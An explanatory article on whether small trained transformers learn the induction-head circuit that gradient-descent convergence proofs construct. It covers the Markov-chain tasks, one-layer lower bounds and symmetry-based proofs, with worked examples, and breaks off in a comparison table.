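# Whether small trained transformers learn the circuits that convergence proofs construct

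## The induction circuit and three ways a trained model can match it

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Large language models are transformers with billions of weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), but a transformer can also be tiny, with two layers and an alphabet of three letters. At that size, theorists can prove results about how training changes the weights, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs, can inspect nearly every weight directly. Both groups have extensively studied the induction circuit, a small mechanism that continues a pattern by looking up what followed last time. Several proofs show that gradient descent, the standard training method of repeatedly nudging the weights to reduce the error, produces this circuit in a simplified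 transformer. Whether ordinary small transformers also learn it is an empirical question.

Researchers found the induction circuit in trained models before the convergence theorems appeared. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed language models with at most two layers and found attention heads they named induction heads, which appeared only in the two-layer models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked these heads through the training of 34 transformers and defined them precisely.

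### Attention and the residual stream

The model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and letters from a small alphabet in the toy tasks. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and in many designs adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way a later layer receives an earlier layer's results. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

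Attention heads move information between positions. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The score of position $j$ is the dot product of the two:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

The scores depend on the two matrices only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the query–key matrix, which determines where the head attends. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Later positions get no weight because they include the token the model is trained to predict.

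The value matrix $W_V$ selects which part of the source vector the head copies, and the output matrix $W_O$ determines which part of the receiving vector it is added to. Each position $j$ contributes $W_O W_V x_j$, scaled by its attention weight, and the head adds the sum to the stream at position $i$. Full-size transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own, but many of the toy models leave them out.

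### A task that needs the circuit

The main test bed is the in-context Markov chain task, which two groups studied at about the same time: Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, and Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. In a Markov chain the next symbol depends only on the current one, through a table of transition probabilities. The experimenters draw a fresh random table for every sequence. Memorising a table is useless, because the next sequence comes from a different one, so the model has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence in front of it. The obvious estimate is a count:

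$$\hat\pi(s' \mid s) = \frac{\text{number of times } s' \text{ followed } s}{\text{number of times any symbol followed } s}$$

"Learning" has two meanings in this literature. Learning in context means making this estimate with the weights fixed, while learning by gradient descent means changing the weights until the model can make it.

In the sequence A B A C A B A, the current token is the final A. The earlier A's were followed by B, C and B, so the estimated next-token probabilities are two thirds for B and one third for C. The induction circuit computes this estimate with two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the previous one and copies that token forward. An induction head in the second layer then finds positions whose preceding token equals the current token, and copies the tokens at those positions.

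Edelman and colleagues write this out with a residual stream of three slots, which hold the position's own token, the token before it, and the output. The previous-token head fills the second slot. The induction head compares the first slot at the current position with the second slot at every position so far, and writes the tokens it copies into the third slot. The table shows the result for the example, with a start symbol in front.

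| Position | Own token | Previous-token head writes | Induction head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | start |
| 1 | A | start | no match: even mix of everything so far |
| 2 | B | A | no match: even mix of everything so far |
| 3 | A | B | B |
| 4 | C | A | no match: even mix of everything so far |
| 5 | A | C | half B, half C |
| 6 | B | A | A |
| 7 | A | B | two thirds B, one third C |

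At position 7 the query is A. Positions 2, 4 and 6 have an A in their second slot, so they tie for the highest score and each get a third of the attention. Their own tokens are B, C and B. The attention in rows without a match is a side effect of softmax, because its weights must sum to one.

The other positions drop to exactly zero weight only when the scores are infinitely large, but moderate scores come close. If each match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the three matches already receive about 99 percent of the attention.

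The start symbol prevents a false match at position 1. Without it, position 1 can attend only to itself, so the previous-token head writes an A there, as if an A had come before it. The induction head then finds four matches instead of three, and the prediction becomes one half B, one quarter C and one quarter A. The extra match would hardly matter in a long sequence, but it has a large effect in a seven-letter example. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a manual for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, gives another fix, which is to forbid positions from attending to themselves and set the first position's attention to zero as a special case.

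The raw count is also not the best possible prediction. Edelman and colleagues show that if every transition table is equally likely beforehand, the optimal estimate adds one to each count, giving $(c+1)/(N+k)$, where $c$ is the count for a symbol, $N$ the total and $k$ the size of the alphabet. In the example, this gives one half for B, one third for C and one sixth for A. A should keep some probability because three observations are weak evidence that A never follows A. A prediction of zero also makes the usual training loss infinite if the symbol appears, so Nichani and colleagues add a small constant to the predictions. The raw and add-one estimates converge as the sequence grows, but on short sequences a well-trained model has a reason to deviate from the textbook circuit.

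### Why one layer is not enough

The induction head has to score position $j$ by the token at position $j-1$. A one-layer model cannot do this because the key at position $j$ comes from the residual stream at $j$, which holds only that position's own token and location before any attention. A head in an earlier layer has to write information about the token at $j-1$ into that stream.

Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by letting each head blend the key at a position with the key from the position before it, in a learned proportion. This builds the previous-token step into the architecture. One-layer models, which normally gain very little from a longer context, did gain from it after this change, and deeper models developed the ability earlier in training.

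A single layer with many heads, or very large ones, could still solve the task another way. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study how large that layer must be for a closely related task, in which the model outputs the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token instead of averaging over all occurrences. They show that a one-layer transformer solves this task on every sequence of length $n$ only if $h \times m \times p$ grows at least in proportion to $n$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the length of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits per number. A two-layer transformer can solve it with constant $h$ and $m$ and with $p$ of order $\log n$.

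The proof uses a one-layer transformer to solve a messaging problem. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has an index and wants the bit at that place. They build one sequence by putting a marker from Bob before each of Alice's bits, with a question mark at the place he wants and a zero everywhere else. The sequence ends with another question mark, where a correct transformer must output the bit Bob wants. In a single layer, Alice's bits affect this last position only through one weighted average and one normalising total per head. Alice could send Bob those numbers, about $hmp$ bits in all, and he could finish the calculation. Bob cannot recover an arbitrary bit from a message of fewer than $k$ bits, so $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$.

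This theorem constrains one-layer models only on long sequences. One head with vectors of 64 numbers at 32 bits each has $hmp = 2{,}048$, so the bound rules out nothing for a sequence of a hundred symbols. The evidence that small one-layer models do poorly in practice comes from training them. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) used sequences in which certain trigger tokens are always followed by a token specific to that sequence. With a fixed set of triggers, a two-layer model predicted those tokens with over 99 percent accuracy after their first appearance, while a one-layer model got around 55 percent.

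### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Transformers implement induction heads" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them may say very little about the others.

It can mean that a construction exists, in the sense that someone has written down weights that solve the task, as in the three-slot design above. This shows that the architecture can express a solution, but not that training would find those weights. A task can also have several constructions, so a claim that a trained model found one has to specify which. *What One Cannot, Two Can (2025)* deals with higher-order chains, where the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols. An earlier construction for this problem used three layers with one head each. The paper gives another with two heads in the first layer and one in the second, and then shows that two layers with one head each suffice. All three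 constructions represent the same estimator.

A match can also mean that training provably reaches the circuit. A convergence theorem proves this for a stated model, training procedure and data. It can cover much less than a construction does, even within one paper. The representation result in *What One Cannot, Two Can* covers chains of any order, while its gradient descent result covers first-order chains in a simplified model.

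A match can also mean that a particular trained model contains the circuit, which can be established only by examining that model. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) provides evidence of this kind. It trained a two-layer transformer to near-perfect accuracy, then cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output while leaving the second layer's activations unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 percent. The first layer therefore contributed almost nothing directly to the answer, as expected if its role is to supply the second layer.

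Nichani and colleagues make all three claims, each about a different object. Their construction is a setting of weights for a full two-layer model. Their theorem concerns a reduced model, in which they fix most of those weights at zero and train only two blocks. In their experiments, they train the full model with no weights fixed at zero. They chose which weights to fix in the reduced model by looking at the trained models, so the theorem and the experiments are not independent.

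### Weights, roles and functions

Whether a small trained transformer matches the constructed circuit depends on how detailed the comparison is.

The strictest standard is a match in weights, which requires the trained matrices to have large entries in the same blocks as the construction and small entries everywhere else. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, one block of the first layer links each position to the one before it, one block of the second layer checks whether tokens are equal, and one block of the output matrix passes the copied token through. For a seven-letter sequence over three letters, the three matrices have 620 entries in total, of which only about a dozen are nonzero. The sizes of those entries need not match, because the construction sends them to infinity and training stops at finite values.

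In an ordinary transformer, it is hard to compare the trained weights with those of a constructed circuit. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so two models can run the same circuit with very different weights. Nichani and colleagues avoid this problem by using a disentangled transformer, whose layers append their outputs to the residual stream instead of adding them, so each piece of information keeps its own place. They show that this version can express the same computations as an ordinary attention-only transformer, but gradient descent may still behave differently on the two.

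A match in roles requires only that some head attends to the previous token, some later head matches and copies, and the second depends on the first, wherever they sit in the weights. Olsson and colleagues similarly define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it must raise that token's predicted probability. A suggestive attention pattern alone is weak evidence, because the model may not be using it. The standard check is ablation, which removes or replaces a component's output to see how the model's behaviour changes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two results of such experiments. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with everything else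 disabled. Several heads can fill the same role, in which case removing any one of them may do little damage.

The weakest standard is a match in function, which requires only that the model's output probabilities agree with the circuit's. Edelman and colleagues track this during training by measuring the distance between a model's predictions and those of several simple strategies, including one that predicts from counts of which symbol followed which. Such tests show agreement only on the sequences tested, and a different internal mechanism could produce the same probabilities.

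If the entries are large enough, a match in weights implies the other two matches, but neither of the weaker matches guarantees a stronger one. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare independently trained networks with one another. They find decent evidence that such networks converge on the same algorithms, and less evidence that their internal representations converge. If that carries over to the comparison with theory, trained models should match the constructed circuit in roles more often than in weights, which are what the convergence theorem of Nichani and colleagues describes.

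## What the convergence proofs show and what they assume

A proof that gradient descent learns the induction circuit has to show how training produces the previous-token head. At the start of training, nothing distinguishes the previous position from the others. A head at position 50 can attend to any of fifty positions, and attending to the correct one doesn't improve the prediction until an induction head uses the result. Nichani and colleagues prove, for a heavily simplified model, that the first useful gradient already points to the correct position. Later proofs use symmetries in the data instead. Some of them freeze fewer weights but establish less about where training ends.

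### Sequences with a hidden tree

The theorem by Nichani and colleagues covers a broader task than the in-context Markov chain. Each position $i$ has at most one parent $p(i)$, which is some earlier position, and the symbol at $i$ depends only on the symbol at its parent. These links form one or more trees over the positions. The trees are the same in every sequence, while the transition table is new each time. A sequence of length $T$ over $S$ symbols comes about in four steps:

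1. Draw a transition table $\pi$ from a prior distribution over tables.
2. Give each position without a parent a symbol drawn from $\mu$, the long-run symbol frequencies of that table.
3. Give each position with a parent a symbol drawn from the table's row for the parent's symbol.
4. Replace the last symbol by one drawn uniformly from the alphabet, and ask for the symbol that follows it under $\pi$.

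If every position's parent is the position just before it, the task is the in-context Markov chain task. If each even position's parent is the odd position just before it, the sequence is a list of question–answer pairs, and the rule that determines the answers changes from sequence to sequence.

The tree never changes, so the model can store it in its weights, but the model has to estimate the table from the context. In the theorem, the first attention layer stores the tree and the second estimates the table. For a Markov chain, storing the tree means having a previous-token head.

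### The reduced model

The starting point is a disentangled transformer. Its residual stream at each position begins with $S$ slots for the symbol and $T$ slots for the position. Each group has a one in the matching slot and zeros elsewhere. Each head appends its output to the stream, so with one head per layer, each layer doubles the stream's length. For a seven-letter sequence over three letters, the stream has 10 numbers at the start, 20 after the first layer and 40 after the second. A single matrix replaces the query–key product, and the output matrix absorbs the value matrices.

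This disentangled model is as expressive as an ordinary attention-only transformer, but the equivalence proof by Nichani and colleagues uses an ordinary transformer whose residual stream is as wide as the disentangled model's final one, which is 40 numbers in this example. In a narrower stream, the heads' outputs have to overlap, so the construction's layout, which keeps them separate, may not fit.

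Their reduced model trains only two blocks: $A^{(1)}$, a $T \times T$ matrix in the first layer that scores pairs of positions, and $A^{(2)}$, an $S \times S$ matrix in the second layer that scores pairs of symbols. All other attention entries stay at zero, and the output matrix simply passes the copied symbol through. Write $X$ for the matrix whose rows mark the symbol at each position, and $x_T$ for its last row. The reduced model is

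$$f(s_{1:T}) = X^\top\,\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}(A^{(1)})\,X\,{A^{(2)}}^\top x_T\Big)$$

The inner softmax is the first layer's attention pattern, with later positions masked out. Multiplying it by $X$ gives the symbols each position attends to. $A^{(2)}$ compares these symbols with the current symbol, the outer softmax turns the comparison into attention weights, and the final multiplication sums the weights for each symbol.

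In the seven-letter example, this model has 37 trainable parameters, compared with 620 in the full disentangled model. More importantly, the reduction fixes most of the circuit's design before training. The first head can use only positions, and the second can only compare the current symbol with fetched symbols. The model still has to learn which earlier position to fetch from and how strongly to weight a match.

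### Training in two stages

Gradient descent trains $A^{(1)}$ in the first stage while $A^{(2)}$ stays frozen, then trains $A^{(2)}$ in the second stage while $A^{(1)}$ stays frozen. $A^{(1)}$ starts at zero, so every position initially attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. $A^{(2)}$ starts at $\beta_0 I$, a very small multiple of the identity matrix.

An identity matrix in this block makes attention favor positions whose fetched symbol equals the current symbol, which is the matching rule of an induction head. The small starting value is necessary: the first-layer gradient is proportional to $\beta_0$, so with $\beta_0 = 0$ the first stage of training would make no progress. The theorists therefore start with a weak induction head and prove that gradient descent builds the previous-token head in the layer below, then strengthens the match.

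The proof also uses the population loss, the average loss over every sequence the task can produce. Real training estimates this average from batches, which adds noise that the theorem leaves out.

### What the theorem guarantees

The prior over transition tables has to meet four conditions, which share a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

- No transition probability is below $\gamma/S$.
- The current symbol carries at least a set amount of information about the next one.
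- Relabelling the symbols leaves the prior unchanged.
- Averaged over the prior, every transition has probability $1/S$.

A positive fraction of the positions must also have a parent, and the sequence must be long enough. The relevant length is $T_{\text{eff}}$, which is $T$ divided by the largest number of leaves on any tree. A Markov chain has a single leaf, so $T_{\text{eff}} = T$. If every position had position 1 as its parent, $T_{\text{eff}}$ would be close to 1 however long the sequence was. This makes sense because such a sequence contains information about what follows one symbol and almost nothing about the rest of the table.

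When $T_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds some polynomial in $1/\gamma$ and $S$, there are learning rates and stage lengths for which the trained model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$L(\hat\theta) - L^* \lesssim \frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_{i,p(i)} \ge 1 - O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{T}\right)$$

Here $L^*$ is the loss of a predictor that knows the true table, $c$ is a constant, and $a_{i,p(i)}$ is the first-layer attention from position $i$ to its parent. The second bound holds for every position that has a parent. For Markov chains, it means that the first head puts nearly all its attention on the previous position, which is a precise and testable claim about weights.

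The loss bound is much weaker. The exponent in the last line of the proof is $\gamma/24$, with $\gamma$ below 1. Even in the best case, and ignoring the logarithm, the sequence would have to become about 17 million times longer for the bound to halve. The bound is not a forecast of how well a trained model does, because the proof only requires the bound to go to zero and does little to optimize the rate.

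The guarantee for the second layer is loose as well. This layer gives a matching position $e^{\beta}$ times the weight of a non-matching one, and the proof follows $\beta$ only until this factor reaches roughly $T^{1/12}$. For a sequence of a thousand symbols, the factor would be less than two with the constants set to one. In the construction, it goes to infinity. So the theorem establishes the previous-token head precisely, but for the induction head it mostly shows that matches get more weight, without showing that the preference becomes as strong as in the construction.

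A companion result shows that the trained model also predicts well on transition tables that the prior would rarely produce, as long as no transition probability falls below $\gamma/S$. The model cannot have memorised such tables, which supports the view that it makes its estimates from the context.

### Why the parent gets the largest gradient

The proof of the first stage starts from the fact that $\beta_0$ is tiny. The second layer then attends almost evenly, and the prediction is close to $\hat\mu(s')$, the frequency of each symbol $s'$ in the sequence. The first layer only contributes a small correction. If the current symbol is $s$, and $a_i(s)$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that lands on copies of $s$, then

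$$f(s') \approx \hat\mu(s') + \frac{\beta_0}{T}\sum_i \big(\mathbf{1}[s_i = s'] - \hat\mu(s')\big)\,a_i(s)$$

In words, a position that has fetched the current symbol gets a slightly larger vote, and it votes for its own symbol. Suppose position $i$ attends a little more to position $j$. Its vote grows in those cases where $j$ holds the current symbol $s$. That lowers the loss if the symbol at $i$ really does tend to follow $s$. Averaging over tables, sequences and current symbols gives each pair of positions a score:

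$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}\;P(s_j = s,\; s_i = s')\right] - 1$$

The fraction measures how much more likely $s'$ is after $s$ than in general, and the probability is how often the pair $(s, s')$ occurs at positions $j$ and $i$. So the score is high when the two positions regularly hold pairs that are likely transitions.

In a long sequence, a gradient step changes the entry $A^{(1)}_{ij}$ by an amount proportional to

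$$a_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_k a_{ik}\,g_{ik}\Big)$$

An entry rises if its score is above the attention-weighted average of its row and falls if its score is below it. Since all entries in a row start equal, the one with the highest score becomes the largest and stays the largest. The remaining step is to show that the highest-scoring entry is always the parent.

At the parent, the pair $(s, s')$ has probability $\mu(s)\,\pi(s'\mid s)$, so the score becomes

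$$g_{i,p(i)} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s'\mid s)^2}{\mu(s')}\right] - 1$$

This is a known quantity, the chi-squared mutual information between the two symbols. For two random variables $Y$ and $Z$ it is defined as

$$I(Y;Z) = \sum_{y,z}\frac{P(y,z)^2}{P(y)\,P(z)} - 1$$

It is zero when the variables are independent and grows with the strength of their dependence.

For any other earlier position $j$, the score mixes two things: the one-step transition table and the actual relation between $s_j$ and $s_i$. A product of two numbers is never larger than the average of their squares. Applying this to each term of the sum yields

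$$g_{ij} \le \tfrac12\, I(s_i; s_{p(i)}) + \tfrac12\, I(s_i; s_j)$$

with both information terms averaged over the tables.

By the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, if $W$ affects $Z$ only through $Y$, then $W$ carries no more information about $Z$ than $Y$ does. In the tree, every path from $i$ to an earlier position runs through the parent of $i$. The second term is therefore at most as large as the first, and $g_{ij}$ cannot exceed $g_{i,p(i)}$. The conditions on the prior make the inequality strict, with a gap of at least $\gamma^3/2S$.

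This argument does not cover position $i$ itself, because nothing carries more information about a symbol than the symbol itself. For this case, the proof relies on the condition that every transition has average probability $1/S$, which makes the score of $i$ with itself exactly zero.

The procedure resembles an algorithm that Chow and Liu published in 1968, which recovers a tree by linking the variables that share the most information. Gradient descent does approximately the same thing in the first stage.

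### A worked example with two symbols

In one example, a Markov chain generates sequences of A and B. In half the sequences, called sticky, the next symbol repeats the last one with probability 0.9. In the other half, it repeats with probability 0.1, so the sequence mostly alternates. A and B are equally frequent in both cases, so $\mu = 0.5$.

In a sticky sequence the fraction $\pi(s'\mid s)/\mu(s')$ is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for equal symbols and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for different ones. In an alternating sequence these values swap. A score is one less than the average of the two values, weighted by the probabilities that the two positions hold equal or different symbols.

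One position back, the symbols are equal with probability 0.9 in a sticky sequence and 0.1 in an alternating one:

$$1.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 - 1 = 0.64 \quad\text{(sticky)}$$
$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 1.8 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.64 \quad\text{(alternating)}$$

Two positions back, the symbols are equal if the chain repeated twice or switched twice. That has probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ in both kinds of sequence:

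$$1.8 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0.18 - 1 = 0.512 \quad\text{(sticky)}$$
$$0.2 \times 0.82 + 1.8 \times 0.18 - 1 = -0.512 \quad\text{(alternating)}$$

Three positions back, the probability of equal symbols is 0.756 in a sticky sequence and 0.244 in an alternating one:

$$1.8 \times 0.756 + 0.2 \times 0.244 - 1 = 0.4096 \quad\text{(sticky)}$$
$$0.2 \times 0.244 + 1.8 \times 0.756 - 1 = 0.4096 \quad\text{(alternating)}$$

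| Attends to | Sticky | Alternating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| One back | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Two back | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Three back | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The score at distance $k$ is $\lambda^{k+1}$, where $\lambda = 0.8$ for sticky sequences and $\lambda = -0.8$ for alternating ones. When $k$ is odd, the exponent is even and the score is positive for both kinds of sequence, but when $k$ is even, the two scores have opposite signs and cancel.

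The zero at two positions back arises because the head has to use one attention pattern for both kinds of sequence, and only the odd distances help in both. Within any one sequence, the symbol two positions back predicts the current symbol fairly well. But in alternating sequences it tends to equal the current symbol while the one-step rule calls for a switch, so a vote based on it points the wrong way.

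Position 4 can attend to itself and the three positions before it, and its average score at the start is about 0.26. The first step therefore raises the entries for one and three positions back. As attention shifts towards the previous position, the weighted average rises above 0.41. From then on, the entry for three positions back also falls, and attention concentrates on the previous position.

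The first row of the table shows why there is a condition on average transition probabilities. If all the sequences were sticky, the current position would score 0.80 and the previous position only 0.64, so the head would learn to attend to the current position. The condition is stricter than this example requires, because by the same formula the previous position keeps the highest score until more than 90 percent of the sequences are sticky.

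The example also shows how cautious the general bounds are. The smallest transition probability is 0.1, so $\gamma$ must be below 0.2. The guaranteed gap between the best and second-best scores is then about 0.002, whereas the actual gap is 0.23. In a finite sequence, the scores have an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the constant in front of that error were one, the error would shrink to 0.002 after 250,000 symbols and to 0.23 after about twenty. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a short experiment will agree with the prediction, but the mechanism makes agreement unsurprising.

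### The second stage, and the case of several parents

Once the first layer attends to the parents, the second stage is simpler. The symbols are interchangeable, so training keeps the diagonal entries of $A^{(2)}$ equal to each other, and likewise the off-diagonal entries. Adding a constant to every entry doesn't change the softmax, so the only number left to learn is $\beta$, the strength of the match. Nichani and colleagues show that the gradient on $\beta$ is approximately another measure of mutual information between a symbol and its parent. This measure is positive, so $\beta$ grows until it reaches the order of $\log T_{\text{eff}}$.

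The proof covers only the case where each position has one parent. If a symbol depends on the last two or three symbols, the natural construction uses one first-layer head per parent. Nichani and colleagues give this construction but do not prove that training converges to it. Such a proof is difficult because the heads are interchangeable. If two of them start with identical weights, they get identical gradients and stay identical, so the proof has to follow how small random differences decide which head attends to which parent. For the same reason, the researchers had to start from small random weights in their experiments with several parents.

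The same gap appears in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, whose training result also stops at first-order chains.

### Proofs from symmetry

The second-stage argument works because the symbols are interchangeable, which restricts the gradient to a simple form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) applies that idea to an entire two-layer model, with all its weights trained at once.

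In their task, the model receives a list of $N$ items, each followed by its label. One item then appears again, and the model has to output its label. Items, labels and position markers are random vectors that change with every sequence. Each label has the same position marker as its item, but with the two halves swapped. This swap, written as a matrix $M$, is the only fixed relation between an item and its label. A head that learns $M$ can attend from each label to its item, which is this task's version of attending to the previous token.

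The model is again a disentangled transformer with one head per layer, followed by a linear output layer. With 100-dimensional vectors, the model has 280,000 weights. The theorem assumes that all weights start at zero and that training uses the population loss. It also assumes that the data distribution stays the same when the same rotation or reflection is applied to all the items and labels, or to all the position markers. Under these assumptions, 19 numbers describe all the weights at every step of training, whatever the size of the vectors.

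The proof goes by induction over training steps. Suppose the weights have the required structure now, and consider one block $G$ of the average gradient. Rotating all the items and labels by a matrix $E$ turns this block into $E G E^\top$. But the rotated data have the same distribution as the original data, so the average gradient cannot have changed. Hence

$$G = E\,G\,E^\top \quad\text{for every orthogonal matrix } E$$

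Very few matrices have this property. In two dimensions, write $G$ as

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}$$

Flipping the sign of the second coordinate turns $b$ into $-b$ and $c$ into $-c$, so both must be zero. Swapping the two coordinates exchanges $a$ and $d$, so they must be equal. The block is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, and the same argument works in any dimension. A block that links contents to positions must be zero, because flipping the sign of all the contents but not the positions would reverse the block's sign. For blocks that link positions to positions, the rotation has to preserve the swap, so both the identity and $M$ are allowed. The gradient therefore has the same structure as the weights, and the weights keep that structure after the next step. All-zero weights also have this structure, which gives the base case of the induction.

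The count of 19 is the sum $3 + 12 + 4$ over the first layer, the second layer and the output layer. The first layer has one number for comparing contents with contents and two for comparing positions with positions. In the second layer, the query and the key can each draw on the original vectors or on what the first head fetched, which makes four combinations with three numbers each. The output layer can read contents from four places, with one number for each.

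Unlike the theorem by Nichani and colleagues, this one assumes no frozen weights or training stages, but it does not prove that training reaches the induction circuit. The 19-number description also fits the all-zero model and many others that do not solve the task. In the experiments, only three of the numbers became large, and these three make up the induction circuit: the first head's use of $M$, the second head's match between the current item and the fetched one, and the output layer's copying of what the second head retrieved.

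Muşat and colleagues do prove that the circuit emerges when they keep only those three numbers and hold the other 16 at zero. This second theorem also assumes that all the vectors are orthogonal and have length one, that training follows a continuous gradient flow, and that the query always repeats the last item in the list. All three numbers then pass ½ in a fixed order, starting with the output layer and ending with the first head. The time until the last one passes ½ grows with the square of the number of pairs.

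### An invariant subspace for a larger class of tasks

Rotating random vectors is a convenient symmetry, but real symbols have fixed vectors, and some pairs of symbols go together in every text. A follow-up paper, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), replaces the rotations with relabellings. The context is now a list of short blocks of symbols, and the model has to complete the last block. These tasks include looking up the partner of a repeated symbol, chained lookups, where the answer to one lookup is the question for the next, and in-context $n$-grams, where the model has to match several symbols at once.

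The vocabulary has common symbols, which come in fixed pairs, and rare symbols, whose vectors change from sequence to sequence. A model can therefore answer some questions from a memorised list of pairs, which is called in-weights learning. Relabelling the common symbols while keeping the pairs together leaves the data distribution unchanged. Shifting the position markers of all the blocks also leaves it unchanged, because each block starts at a random offset. The proof shows that neither change affects any attention score or the loss, and by the argument above the average gradient must respect both symmetries.

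The result is a subspace of the weights in which every direction has a readable meaning. For blocks of two symbols there are four elementary comparisons: same symbol, paired symbol, same position and previous position. With two layers and one head each, the subspace has 28 dimensions:

- The first layer can use the four comparisons, which gives 4 dimensions.
- The second layer can apply each of them to the original vectors or to what the first head wrote, separately for query and key, which gives 16.
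- The output layer can read from four places and return either the symbol it finds there or that symbol's partner, which gives 8.

The canonical induction circuit uses three of these directions, and a fourth implements the memorised list of pairs. The subspace contains both solutions, so the theorem alone is not enough to predict which one a model will learn.

Musat and colleagues prove that this subspace is invariant, meaning that if the weights start inside it, gradient descent on the population loss keeps them there. They do not prove that it attracts weights that start elsewhere. For example, suppose the loss is $x^2 - y^2$. A model that starts with $y = 0$ stays on that line, because the gradient there has no component in the $y$ direction. But if $y$ starts at one millionth, gradient descent makes it grow, and the model moves away from the line. The line is therefore invariant but repels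 nearby points. An ordinary random initialization almost never lies exactly inside a 28-dimensional subspace of a model with thousands of weights, so a prediction about ordinary training would need the subspace to attract weights from outside it. The evidence that it does comes from their two-layer runs, in which the weights aligned with the subspace during training.

The theorem also assumes that more of the model is frozen than the 19-number result does. Each head's frozen value and output matrices copy information into a reserved part of the residual stream, which is another form of the disentangled transformer. Musat and colleagues sketch how the argument might extend to trainable value matrices but give no complete proof. But the theorem covers any number of layers and heads, and all the remaining weights train together.

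Two further theorems in the same paper concern the competition between the memorised pairs and the induction circuit. Let $f_r$ be the share of rare symbols, and $f_v$ the share of common symbols that appear with an unusual partner. Once the model has fully memorised the pairs, the gradient on the induction circuit shrinks by the factor

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

up to an error that vanishes for a large vocabulary. The reason is simple. Memorisation already answers the remaining questions, so they no longer contribute to the gradient. If 10 percent of the symbols are rare and 20 percent of the common ones have an unusual partner, the induction circuit gets 28 percent of the gradient it would otherwise have. In the other direction, if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long context instead of once, the gradient on the induction circuit is about $b$ times as large. These results tie the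 emergence of the circuit to properties of the data that an experimenter can set, which makes them easier to test than a statement about a limit.

### Other routes to the circuit

Bietti and colleagues analyze only three gradient steps, one on each of three matrices, in a model that represents tokens as fixed random vectors. Random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, so a single gradient step can store a list of associations in a matrix, and three such lists make up an induction circuit. Nichani and colleagues describe this argument as heuristic and point out that it requires an alphabet much larger than the context length, whereas their own theorem requires a long sequence over a small alphabet.

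Edelman and colleagues analyse two gradient steps on two-state Markov chains, in a model with linear attention, which drops the softmax. Dropping it makes the gradients easy to compute by hand, but it also means that raising one entry in a row of the attention matrix no longer lowers the others.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, study a model closer to a full transformer, with several heads in the first layer, a feed-forward layer and normalization. They still train it in stages, and it learns in-context $n$-grams. Training converges to a model in which the first-layer heads copy recent symbols to each position, the feed-forward layer selects the relevant ones, and the second attention layer compares the selections. The selection rule is again a version of chi-squared mutual information, so the idea behind the first-stage proof of Nichani and colleagues also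 applies to this richer architecture.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, study a target that mixes an in-context lookup with a competing fixed rule on the last few symbols. They train one layer at a time and show that the model learns the fixed rule first, then switches abruptly to the induction circuit.

In these proofs, the more freedom training has, the weaker the conclusion. The one theorem that leaves every weight of its model free predicts a set of possible weights but does not guarantee that the circuit appears. The theorems with that guarantee fix most of the circuit's parts, or the order of training, beforehand. None of the proofs covers the usual experiment, where all the weights of an ordinary transformer start at random and train together on sampled batches.

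| Proof | Data | Architecture | Frozen parts | Initialization | Predicted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | Fixed tree, new transition table per sequence | Two disentangled layers, one head each | All but two blocks, which train in turn | First block zero, second a tiny multiple of the identity | First head attends to the parent with weight at least $1 - O(1/T)$; second head matches equal symbols |
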